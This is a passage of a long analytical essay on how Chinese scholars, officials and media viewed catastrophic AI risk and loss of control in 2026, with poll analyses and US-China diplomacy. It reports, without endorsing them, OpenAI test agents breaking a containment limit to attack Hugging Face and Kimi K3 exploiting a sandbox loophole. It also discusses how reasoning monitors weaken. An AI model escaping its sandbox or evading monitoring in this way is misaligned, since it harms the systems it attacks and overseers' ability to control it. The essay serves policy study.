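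A monitor that checks an agent's steps one at a time could therefore approve all of them and still miss the break-in. The chance of at least one bad step also grows with the number of steps. If each step has one chance in 1,000 of going beyond what the agent's owner would allow, the chance that the agent stays within bounds is only about 37% over 1,000 steps and less than 1% over 5,000.

Nine days earlier, Wen Ping had written in *Qiushi* that AI remained materialised labour and that the danger came from people letting algorithms decide for them. In Zhong Yan's account, AI can be dangerous even when people don't do this. That account is close to the argument Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and their co-authors made in *Science* in 2024. It also fits the view that AI is a tool, since a tool without a mind can still pursue a goal in ways nobody wants.

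Zhong Yan reports that experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan describes a growing body of opinion that the risk is "real" (真实存在) and sides with it.

Zhong Yan blames Washington, saying that American policy lets the market lead and puts little emphasis on safety, and that this incident is proof of the consequences. In Zhong Yan's view, the European Union makes the opposite mistake, regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

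The incident is weak evidence for Zhong Yan's argument. OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were, which a strict regulator would have demanded, and its containment failed. China's rules would not obviously have helped, because they exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. Zhong Yan could argue more convincingly that a regulator with power over laboratories could have required such tests to run on machines with no route to the internet, but that is an argument for regulating research in both countries. Chinese models have also behaved in similar ways. The Korea Times cites a finding by Frontier Security, an American firm, that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment used for a cybersecurity test.

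Zhong Yan firmly opposes refusing to develop AI, but wants governments to speed up regulation as development continues. Zhong Yan also says companies should give agents defined powers and limits, record their actions so that people can trace them, and warn users of risks. These measures would help with commercial agents, but would have done less in the OpenAI test, where the agents broke a limit they already had.

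### Xue Lan on what is still to come

*People's Daily* published its interview with Xue at the end of July. He does not mention the attack on Hugging Face. He says he visited the World AI Conference exhibition the day before the interview, so he probably spoke before many people knew who was behind the attack.

Xue told the interviewer that it was essential to prepare in advance, because past experience could not solve new problems. He said society once had several decades or a century to absorb a technology, but one can now arrive "like a tsunami". In 2023 Liang Zheng, vice dean of the institute Xue heads, had been reassured by the history of the car, because engineers kept adding safety features to it for more than a century. A technology that arrives as fast as Xue describes would leave no time for such gradual improvement.

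He also explained why the Chinese worry less about AI than Europeans and Americans do. In Pekingnology's translation (2026), he says that Western societies remember the painful adjustments of earlier industrial revolutions, whereas the technologies of those revolutions reached China already mature. China is now among the leaders, and he thinks it has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as the leading countries did in the first two industrial revolutions.

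Xue said that humanity must retain ultimate control of AI. He brought up a pause himself, noting that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, Xue described what worried people, a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers and nobody can know what level it might reach. He called this "a stage that must be avoided".

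Xue had defended agile governance on Capitol Hill in April, an approach in which officials accept gaps in the rules and repair them later. He now named something they should prevent outright, the closest he came to answering a question his earlier statements had left open. But he did not say whether a pause was the way to prevent it, or who should stop a laboratory that came close to it.

Repair might come too late if a forecast circulating in the Chinese press is right. On 9 August the columnist Yu Huaxin (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* on Sina Finance, passed on the prediction that automated researchers could make ten years of progress in one year or less. At that pace, the technology would advance by five years' worth of ordinary progress while a regulator spent six months agreeing a rule. The prediction depends on research speeding up with the number and speed of AI researchers, but experiments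 also need chips and time. Yu sympathetically presented the definition of existential risk from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and thought safety measures lagged seriously behind.

Xue asked less of China than the danger he described would call for. He said that perhaps only China and the United States could afford to build the largest models, and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States for the time being. If so, laboratories in those two countries will largely determine whether anyone reaches the stage he wants to avoid. He mostly described China's responsibility as helping others to use AI through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which he said would complement the UN, and did not say that China should restrain its own developers.

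### "Always under human control"

Xi Jinping had opened the conference on 17 July, the first time he had attended it, according to Concordia AI. In his speech he asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how they can ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. The news agency Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), lists four proposals. The one on safety calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and describes AI as a "trusted tool" (可信工具).

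The statement that AI must always remain under human control dates from the government's October 2023 initiative, and Zhong Yan repeated it a week after the speech. Xi used a version of it when he met Donald Trump that autumn, warning that "AI must be kept under human control", according to the Korea Times.

The formula can mean several things, as the Hugging Face incident shows. Under the military lawyer Li Qiang's broad definition of loss of control, the agents were out of control as soon as they departed from the goals people intended. Under the strict definition, this is less clear. OpenAI could presumably have shut its agents down at any time, but that ability was of no use while it did not know what they were doing. A government that took "always" literally would therefore have to require laboratories to monitor their experiments continuously as well as fit an off switch.

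Xinhua's version also covers much milder failures. An AI adviser whose users stop thinking for themselves is hardly a trusted tool, but an off switch would not solve that problem. Two governments can easily agree on the phrase because officials can use it to mean chatbots, military commands or a self-improving model.

### What the Americans asked for

By September the calls to slow down were coming from inside the American companies:

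- More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter in July asking the US government for rules that would slow development. In August more than 100 large technology companies promised to provide their best models to bodies such as hospitals, so that these could prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks. Both appear in a *New York Times* report that the translator David Cowhig reproduces beside Chinese coverage in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026).
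- In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed slowing research first and discussing how to deal with the danger. According to Fang, the head of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought that people were exaggerating the danger and saw no need to slow down.
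- On 28 September 22 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on AI that develops AI. Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, reports that they wanted companies to disclose how much of their research AI does, regulators to station supervisors inside companies, and a means of cutting back or pausing development when a company fails safety standards.

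The last group expected that within two years AI would automate most complex research projects in the field, the kind that take people months. They thought that losing control of such systems could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. The calls continued into November, when Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued for slowing down at once. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would. He thinks it lacked the ambition to take over fully and the idea that people were obstacles to overcome.

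The machine in Zhong Yan's paper-clip example removes people because they are obstacles, so Zhong Yan and Christiano largely agree on how AI could come to harm people. But Christiano wants developers to slow down while they still can, and Zhong Yan wants regulators to catch up with developers.

### Beijing's rebuttal and the Chinese press

Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to The Korea Times. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on his fears about AI. Chen put deepfakes, influence operations and cognitive warfare first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published by the Singapore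 broadcaster CNA on 15 September 2026, reported that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

The American letter asked Washington for rules that would bind American companies, and if only the United States slowed down, China would catch up. The suspicion that a slowdown is aimed at China would make sense if the slowdown came with tighter chip controls, or if Washington then pressed China to accept the same limits while it was still behind. Amodei has long argued for chip controls, which gives Chinese officials grounds to suspect that a slowdown would come with them. But the reporting duties and resident supervisors that the 22 researchers proposed would hinder American laboratories regardless of chip exports.

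Chinese media did not always follow the official line. On 10 September the *Global Times* reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, but did not consider the threat imminent. The same day the news site Guancha.cn published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a long commentary on an essay in which Pachocki admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align the most advanced systems. It compares researchers to gardeners tending a greenhouse, because they grow a model from data and cannot explain line by line how it works. One subheading calls the result "digital life", whereas an essay in *Red Flag Manuscripts* had denied in June that AI was a form of life.

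The Guancha.cn commentary also explains why monitoring is getting harder. Developers can watch for bad intentions by reading the draft reasoning that a model writes before it acts. As models use outside tools, talk to many people and work with thousands of other agents, their reasoning becomes entangled with these interactions, and it is harder to keep the draft free from interference. A company that relied on reading drafts would then need another way to know what its agents intended.

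### Who would slow down, and why

*递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), which the technology site Huxiu reposted from the WeChat account APPSO, attributes the whole dispute to commercial interests. It argues that only leading companies can afford expensive safety reviews, so the reviews keep out competitors. It adds that these companies claim stronger AI is the best defence against dangerous AI, which lets them use every warning to raise more money. The article also questions the motives of Nvidia, which sells the chips and would lose sales if development slowed.

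The Chinese participants differed in their views of a slowdown and in their reasons for them.

| Who | Role | View of a slowdown | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Governance scholar | For a slight one | Some mistakes may be irreversible |
| Xue Lan | Governance scholar | Did not commit himself | People must avoid self-improvement without human engineers |
| Zhong Yan | Commentator, *Qiushi* website | Against refusing to develop AI | Governments can regulate faster instead |
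| Chinese government | Official | Against | It sees the calls as a way to hold China back |
| APPSO's writer on Huxiu | Technology media | Distrusts both camps | Each has something to sell |
| Eric Xu | Huawei's rotating chairman | Doubtful | Chinese AI may be too far behind to meet the risks |

Zeng had taken his position in January, eight months before the American debate peaked. The Chinese text in *People's Daily* (2026) is starker than the English excerpts. There he says he would rather slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than chase quick success and lead human society into danger that is 万劫不复 ("beyond all hope of recovery").

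The two governance scholars in the table were therefore the most open to a slowdown, though neither was replying to the September appeals. The direct replies came mainly from officials, executives and journalists. Fang, who is not a governance scholar either, dismisses extinction by a superintelligence as a worry for people who have read too much science fiction, because he thinks present AI is not really intelligent. But he thinks a loss of control could be a major disaster and is becoming more likely, because models can now program themselves and might one day evolve without human intervention.

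Fang's two claims are compatible only if the disaster has some upper limit. He compares self-improving AI to biological evolution, but evolution drove species to extinction without being intelligent. Fang could say that people would notice and stop the process in time, but the July break-in is not encouraging, because the attacked company discovered it before the attacker's owner did.

He also repeats a joke by Hugging Face's chief executive, who compared AI developers describing the danger of AI to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. The joke is a fair warning against taking the companies' word, but global warming is real, so the comparison applies better to the companies' remedies than to their diagnosis. The Huxiu article's suspicion is likewise most useful when a company proposes to answer the danger by building a larger model.

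Xu's argument depends on how far behind China is, but evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese developers had already met some of the same problems. In a paper mentioned by the Korea Times, DeepSeek's chief executive and co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The newspaper also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far China has gone with recursive self-improvement, partly because its researchers use other words for it. In May Concordia AI reported, based on its risk-monitoring platform, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it announced that several models had crossed a key threshold.

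If Xu is right that developers feel the risks only once they get close to them, speeding up would mean Chinese companies learn about a loss of control by experiencing one. They could learn much more safely from OpenAI's accident.

The article on Huxiu is the most useful source for anyone who wants to slow down only the dangerous part of AI development. Its writer describes five levels of autonomy in AI self-improvement. Most systems are at the second or third, where they look for ways to improve and decide what experience to learn from. At the fifth, AI can change the improvement mechanism itself. The remaining obstacles are that models forget old abilities as they learn new ones and that nobody has automated a good researcher's judgement. Xue's "stage that must be avoided" lies near the top of this scale. Regulators could require reports at the third level and human approval for each step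 beyond it, without restricting the chatbots and industrial systems that Beijing wants to spread.

### What experts expected from the talks

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI, and Concordia AI described Chinese experts that month as "cautiously optimistic". Xue, Xiao Qian and Li Yan of CICIR had all recommended practical steps, such as emergency protocols and a channel for reporting serious incidents. None of them proposed starting with a joint limit on training, which, unlike incident reporting, would require at least one side to give up a model.

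In July Xue said there was little reason to expect more from Washington, which suggests that his own hopes were modest. Pekingnology reported that the first dedicated talks were due in mid-September. Shortly before then, according to Concordia AI, China's regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks. On 14 September the standards committee released its third safety framework, which contains the warning about self-accelerating AI. The Korea Times columnist thought the English edition was clearly meant for Western readers.

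The summit later that month produced the channel that scholars had asked for. A Korea Times columnist points out that a channel for reporting incidents works only after something has gone wrong, and that Chinese officials declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon affair of 2023. The columnist would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

The July break-in suggests that a government might also know too little to answer questions over the channel. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington whether the attack was deliberate. But OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible, so an honest American official would have answered that no company had reported anything. The channel would work better if each government knew which laboratories were running autonomous agents and could order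 them to check their records within hours. The 22 researchers' proposals for disclosure and resident supervisors would provide some of that knowledge, at least on the American side.

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The military commitment was the only specific one in the American account, and it would not affect a laboratory where models improve other models. The cautious optimists of May had been right that the two governments would talk, but the talks had produced little on loss of control beyond a way of reporting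 it.

### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

Three days before that meeting, on 16 November, *Qiushi* published an article on what might happen in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). According to jacquesthibs, its author warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a longtime scholar of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

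The literal Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion", used by both Yu and the article on Huxiu, is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the word for a bomb exploding. *Qiushi*'s word, 爆发, also describes the outbreak of an epidemic or a sudden surge in activity. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", which could simply mean a boom in AI. That reading makes little difference to the warning, because a boom that ends with AI systems threatening human survival is as serious as an explosion that does.

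*Qiushi*'s position had changed considerably since July, when Wen Ping asked that technology forever remain a human tool. Zhong Yan wrote on the website that loss of control was a real risk, and in September the third framework noted that recursive self-improvement was accelerating. The November author connected this acceleration to misaligned goals and then to human survival, which Zhong Yan had mentioned only as Musk's view. The cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing wrote in 2025 that existential risks had entered policy, but the document he was interpreting did not use the term as plainly as the November article.

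On the other reading, the article expresses the journal's own view and changes no policy. Its author does not call for slowing down, which supports this reading. An authoritative journal can prepare officials for a new policy, or it can show them the worst case so that they take existing rules seriously. The article came out just before Xi met Trump, but the timing is weak evidence because *Qiushi* appears twice a month, usually around the start and middle.

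A change in policy would show up in rules for laboratories, such as a duty to report automated research or the power to suspend training that the legal scholar Zhou Hui proposed. In October, Concordia AI reported that experts had been drafting AI laws. At the end of the month it reported that China had introduced export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not think would end the release of open models. Export controls do not limit what a laboratory may do inside China.

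Chinese companies talked about recursive self-improvement as ordinary engineering. Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines of March 2024, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. "Fully self-training" may mean only that a model produces its own practice material while engineers supervise, which the red line allows. If it means training without engineers, Zhipu would be aiming at the stage that Xue said people must avoid and that *Qiushi* had just linked to human survival.

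### Preparing for the worst case

On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, the president of CICIR, wrote about new threats to national security on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports his complaint that institutions lag behind technology, which lets risks accumulate where there are no rules. Its examples are deepfakes, cognitive manipulation and biased algorithms that could damage public trust and interfere with the state's decisions. These are closer to Chen Yixin's list than to the warning in *Qiushi* ten days earlier, or to the one Li Yan, who heads an institute within CICIR, gave in 2025.

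Fu wants officials to prepare for the worst possible scenarios, speed up legislation on AI and biotechnology, and strengthen the Party's central leadership over security. He also proposes a national AI-based network that would combine data from government bodies and industries and watch for technological, cyber, financial and biological threats in real time. He acknowledges that AI can create and amplify risks as well as detect them.

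Such a network might detect a cyberattack by an escaped agent sooner than a single company would, especially if the attack hit banks and telecoms at once. It would be less likely to detect the escape itself, because the first signs would be in a laboratory's own logs. Laboratories would have to share those logs, and people would have to be able to check the network's conclusions without relying on another AI system to explain them.

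## How common each view is: surveys and journal counts

By November 2026 Chinese scholars or commentators had defended each of the four positions on catastrophic risk in print, but these publications don't show how common each view is. Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of Chinese scholars of public policy, law and international relations on the subject. The nearest substitutes are polls of other groups, a review of foreign-affairs journals and several collections of quotations. Most of these include few or no governance scholars.

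### Two polls by Zeng Yi's group

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, surveyed 1,032 people online between 18 May and 14 July 2021. They used "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence. They posted the questionnaire on a public platform and shared it on WeChat, so participants largely selected themselves. AI scholars and developers made up 29% of participants, other natural scientists 27% and people in other jobs 38%. Only 5.33%, or about 55 people, were scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Zeng and Sun did not separate law or politics from history or literature, so the number of governance scholars among the 55 is unknown and may be very small.

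68.41% of participants said strong AI poses existential risks to humans, but 77.13% thought people should develop it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. Among 63 participants with honours from Chinese AI societies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 72% saw an existential risk and 79% wanted strong AI.

Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on developing strong AI, but 35 of the 55 (63.64%) still favoured it. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

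When Zeng and Sun asked participants to describe the risks in their own words, the most common answer was that people might be unable to control strong AI. Those participants were not repeating an official slogan, which gives the poll an advantage over later evidence. The questionnaire closed in July 2021, two months before an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control. The Carnegie Endowment dates the first hint of frontier safety concerns in Chinese policy to that call.

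Zeng's group ran its other poll in the days after the pause letter became public, and had 566 answers by 4 April 2023. It offered several answers to the letter's main demand:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not pause | 30.57% |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51% |

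The last answer is a forecast while the others are preferences, so someone who wanted a pause but expected companies to ignore it could have chosen either the first or the last. Support for a pause could therefore have been anywhere from 33% to 63%.

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be compulsory for every large model used in social services, and 90.81% said it should. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause but 81.43% wanted the compulsory framework. Participants from the humanities and social sciences, the poll's closest but still rough match for governance scholars, were more favourable to a pause than those from AI and computer science.

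Some supporters of the pause cited threats to human existence, or even the destruction of the world, while others cited unemployment or secretive companies. The team did not count these reasons separately. The one small count it does give, that 0.15% of participants mentioned competition between nations, cannot be right as stated, because 0.15% of 566 people is less than one person.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

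Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University from 18 to 20 April 2024. They used each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online forum open only to current students, and paid participants between 3 and 20 yuan. They compared answers by university and sex but did not report them by subject of study, and they did not survey governance scholars.

| What Corvino and Li asked | Answers |
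|---|---|
| Whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 25.68% agreed, 60.7% disagreed, 13.62% were neutral or uncertain |
| Whether machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race" | 17.32% agreed, 63.71% disagreed, 18.97% were neutral or uncertain |
| The most likely causes of human extinction | Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics |
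| The most concerning risks from AI | Surveillance came first, with 26.64% of first choices, and existential risk came second |
| Whether AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agreed, 32.59% disagreed |
| Whether to pause large-scale AI development for six months worldwide | 35.16% agreed, 43.29% disagreed |

The 60.7% figure is easy to over-interpret. A student who disagreed with the statement might have feared an escaped superintelligence or a war fought with drones, or might have thought AI would be unsafe even if the two countries cooperated. Disagreeing also matches what the Chinese government says about cooperation. Corvino and Li point out that the question was one of two with political implications, and that participants had given their WeChat IDs to be paid.

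The same students ranked AI last among causes of extinction, but they ranked extinction second among the dangers of AI. These answers are compatible, because a student can think nuclear war is much more likely than an AI catastrophe and still consider extinction one of the worst things AI could cause. But a journalist could use the poll to report either that China's best students hardly fear extinction by AI or that it is their second-greatest worry about the technology.

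Only 17% of these students saw a threat to the human race, against 68% in Zeng and Sun's poll. One reason is that Zeng and Sun asked about the risk from strong AI, which does not yet exist, so participants could see a risk while doubting that strong AI would ever exist. Half of the students expected AI to overtake humans. If 68% of that half had seen a danger, the figure for all the students would have been 34%, still twice the actual one. The rest of the gap could come from the three years between the polls, the different people or the wording. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were but reported how many "agreed", so the answer choices are unclear.

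They also repeated a mistake about the earlier poll, writing that around 90% of its participants expected strong AI only after 2120. The actual figure, 89.08%, is the cumulative share of participants who chose any date, and "after 2120" was the last date offered. The most popular choice was 2050. Readers who trusted this misquotation would conclude that nearly all of Zeng and Sun's participants thought the danger remote.

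Support for a pause was almost the same in the two Chinese polls, at 33% and 35%. The American polls that Corvino and Li cite found 51% to 61% support, but they surveyed adults in general, and students at elite universities may well differ from the Chinese public too.

### International surveys of experts

No international survey appears to have published results for Chinese scholars of policy, law or international relations. The best-known international survey of expert opinion, by AI Impacts, covers AI researchers, so even a separate figure for its Chinese participants would describe computer scientists. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its third poll, and half of those who answered put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more.

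Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who expect doom. If others declined for the same reason, the published results overstate worry about AI. Su and Jia, who argue that experts' messages have exaggerated the fear of AI, might react to such a questionnaire in the same way.

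### Six foreign-affairs journals in 2024

The closest thing to a measure of international-relations scholars' views is a review in *Existential Risk* by John Gittings (2025), a research associate at the SOAS China Institute in London. He searched the 2024 contents of six leading Chinese foreign-affairs journals for articles on the kind of global crisis the Chinese government described in its 2023 proposal for a global community of shared future, where it asked whether human civilisation could survive. He found "only a small number", and those dealt with the subject to a limited extent.

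Gittings gives neither the number nor the total number of articles he looked at, so nobody can turn his finding into a percentage. His research project is also mostly about pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons rather than AI. He singles out a special issue of *World Economics and Politics*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The last essay in that issue briefly listed threats that need a global response, including climate change, terrorism, cross-border crime, pandemics and refugees.

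A shortage of articles about a risk is weak evidence that scholars don't believe in it. International-relations scholars wrote little in 2024 about the kind of crisis Gittings had in mind, which includes nuclear war, though they hardly doubt that nuclear weapons could kill a great many people.

A count limited to these journals would also miss much of the Chinese writing on AI and extinction. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan published their 2024 paper in an electronics industry technical journal, and Yang Qingfeng wrote for general social-science journals. Most of the other articles date from 2025 or later.

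Repeating the exercise with a word search would raise a different problem, because the search could miss relevant papers. Gittings gives the usual Chinese term for existential risk as 生存风险, and says that writers use it mostly when they translate or summarise foreign research. Others write 生存性风险, with an extra character in the middle, and a literal search for one form does not find the other. Searching English translations can instead lead to overcounting. The official English version of the 2023 proposal describes the survival of civilisation as an "existential issue", but the Chinese adjective is 现实, which means "actual" or "realistic". The sentence is about survival in both languages, but a count of "existential" would include a term that the Chinese drafters did not use.

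A better count would sort every article on AI governance by whether its author asserts, rejects, reports or omits the idea of catastrophe. Yao and Zhang would be borderline, because they write that human extinction "is thought" to be the possible end point. The coders would have to decide in advance how to treat such phrases, and two of them should read each article independently to see how often they disagree.

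### Collections of quotations

Wasil and Durgin wrote in 2024 that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" had expressed concern about existential risk, but they did not base this estimate on a count. They began with the Chinese term for AGI, used the results to find further search terms such as 生存风险 ("existential risk"), and gave priority to officials and to academics at institutions that advise them. They explain that they looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are, so their search cannot show what share of Chinese scholars are concerned.

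Their sample is also small. They print seven Chinese statements on safety. Three come from a single official standard on generative AI, and two of those are about illegal or politically unacceptable content. The other four come from a computer science paper, Zhang Ya-Qin, the network-security specialist Fang Bingxing, and Zeng, the only one who could count as a governance scholar.

The July 2026 version of MIRI's memo has twelve entries. Seven quote officials or documents that governments issued or signed, and five are about experts. Zeng appears in four of those five and Xue Lan in two. The only other governance scholar is Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, who argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust in order to "address the existential risks of AI". MIRI calls its list "promising signals" and does not claim that it is a sample. The July version introduced a passage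 from Xi Jinping's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI's 13 October update keeps the quotation but removes that description.

Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July, with an interactive companion website. It also held a safety forum in Shanghai that summer, where Xue and Yoshua Bengio were among the speakers. Although the organisation is unusually well placed to know who in China is worried, for the same reason it probably meets fewer scholars who think the subject is a distraction. It can report new statements and institutions, but it would need a survey to learn how many people agree with those statements.

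Visitors to the same conference for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, formed a different impression. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese regulators as concerned mainly with information security and content control, and much less with catastrophic misuse or systems beyond human control. It adds that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules. This account and MIRI's list can both be accurate, because the list records what leaders say and the account records what visitors heard about daily practice. But the Asia Society also relied on the people its visitors happened to meet, and its remarks concern regulators and companies, not scholars.

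Readership figures have a similar weakness. Duff found that discussions of "AI 2027", an American scenario about runaway AI, drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and discussions of Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" drew nearly 280,000. Among state-affiliated bodies, Duff found only one media outlet that had covered those two texts and one think tank that had discussed a third. Many Chinese readers could have seen the argument, but the view counts do not show whether they accepted it or whether any of them taught public policy.

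### When the worried speak more often

Suppose that 1,000 scholars in China work on AI governance and 200 of them, or 20%, are worried about a catastrophe. If 30% of the worried scholars and 5% of the others speak out, 60 of the 100 who speak out will be worried. Listeners are then likely to believe that 60% of all the scholars are worried, three times the true share.

These percentages are invented, but worried scholars probably speak out more often than unworried ones. Scholars who fear disaster have a reason to warn people, while those who think the danger is negligible rarely write articles saying so. Organisers of safety dialogues also invite the worried scholars, and foreign newsletters translate their work.

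Someone who knew how much more often worried scholars speak than others could correct for the difference. In the example, 60 worried scholars and 40 others speak, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing these odds by the ratio of the two groups' speaking rates gives the odds among all scholars. The worried speak at a rate of 30% and the others at 5%, so the ratio is 6 and the true odds are 0.25 to 1, which is the 20% the example started with. Other ratios would give very different answers from the same 100 speakers.

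| How often the worried speak, compared with the rest | Share of all scholars who are worried, if 60 of 100 voices are |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 75% |
| Equally often | 60% |
| Twice as often | 43% |
| Six times as often | 20% |
| Twelve times as often | 11% |

Nobody has measured what share of Chinese governance scholars are worried about catastrophic AI risk, so the same quotations could come from a field in which three-quarters of scholars are worried or one in which a ninth are.

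The ratio can also change over time. Suppose that 15% of the 200 worried scholars were willing to speak in early 2023, and 30% were willing once official documents had mentioned human control. The worried would rise from 30 of the 70 scholars who spoke (43%) to 60 of 100 (60%), without anyone having changed their mind. This is a reason for caution about the Carnegie Endowment's judgement in 2024 that Chinese views of AI safety had changed markedly. That judgement rests on papers, statements and official documents, which cannot distinguish scholars who had become worried from scholars who had become willing to say so.

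### When the worried stay silent

Politics can produce the opposite error. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 scholars are worried, but only 5% of them say so because the government is promoting AI throughout the economy and a warning might look like opposition. If 30% of the other 400 speak, the 150 scholars who speak include 30 who are worried and 120 who are not. Worried scholars then appear to be 20% of the field when they are actually 60%.

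Anonymous polls should reduce this problem but may not remove it. According to China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, someone who receives a survey link on a phone never learns who the researchers are or whether the government can see the answers. An interviewer at the door is no more reassuring, since the respondent does not know what will happen to the notes. Corvino and Li's survey had a smaller version of this problem because they collected students' WeChat IDs for payment, even though the answers were anonymous.

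Which opinions people hide depends on the question. Now that official documents and Xi himself have called for preventing loss of control, a governance scholar can safely call it a serious risk, and may even feel obliged to, while anyone who thinks the idea is nonsense now has a reason to keep quiet. Scholars who think China should halt its own most advanced training runs also have a reason to keep quiet, because the government has never proposed that.

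Both sceptics about the danger and supporters of drastic remedies could therefore be keeping their views to themselves. Publicly, scholars would then agree that the risk is real and ask for dialogue, early warning and better standards. Much of the published record fits this pattern, but it would look the same if most scholars sincerely held moderate views.

### A study that would settle the matter

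Researchers would first need a sampling frame, which is a list of the people they want to study. One list could contain everyone who has published on AI governance since 2023 in the law, politics and public administration journals of the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, the usual catalogue of leading Chinese journals. A second would cover research staff at the main think tanks, whose reports often stay unpublished. A third would cover scholars in the same departments who do not write about AI, so that researchers could see whether specialists are more worried than their colleagues.

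In a field of 1,000 people, about 280 answers from a random sample give a margin of error of five percentage points. People who do not reply are a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose researchers write to all 1,000 and 280 answer, of whom 84, or 30%, are worried. The true share could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the other 720 are worried, to about 80%, if all of them are. Researchers can narrow this range by choosing 100 of the 720 at random and following up until they answer. If 20 of those 100 were worried, the best estimate for the whole field would be about 23%.

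Participants would also need to believe that nobody could trace their answers. Researchers should not ask for names, phone numbers or WeChat IDs, and should not publish results for groups so small that readers could guess who is in them. For example, a table for "law professors in Shanghai who advise a ministry" might identify somebody.

For the most sensitive question, researchers could use a list experiment. They give half of the participants four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a fifth, for example that China should be ready to halt the training of its own best models. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so the researchers can't tell who agrees with the fifth. If the average is 2.1 in the first half and 2.4 in the second, about 30% agree with the fifth statement. But if the numbers people give typically differ from the average by about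 one statement, 280 answers leave a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the method could detect agreement only if a large group agreed.

Most important, the researchers would have to separate probability, severity and priority. In the ranking that *AI Safety in China #24* reports, CAICT's analysts called loss of control severe but unlikely soon, so they could honestly answer either yes or no if asked only whether they were worried.

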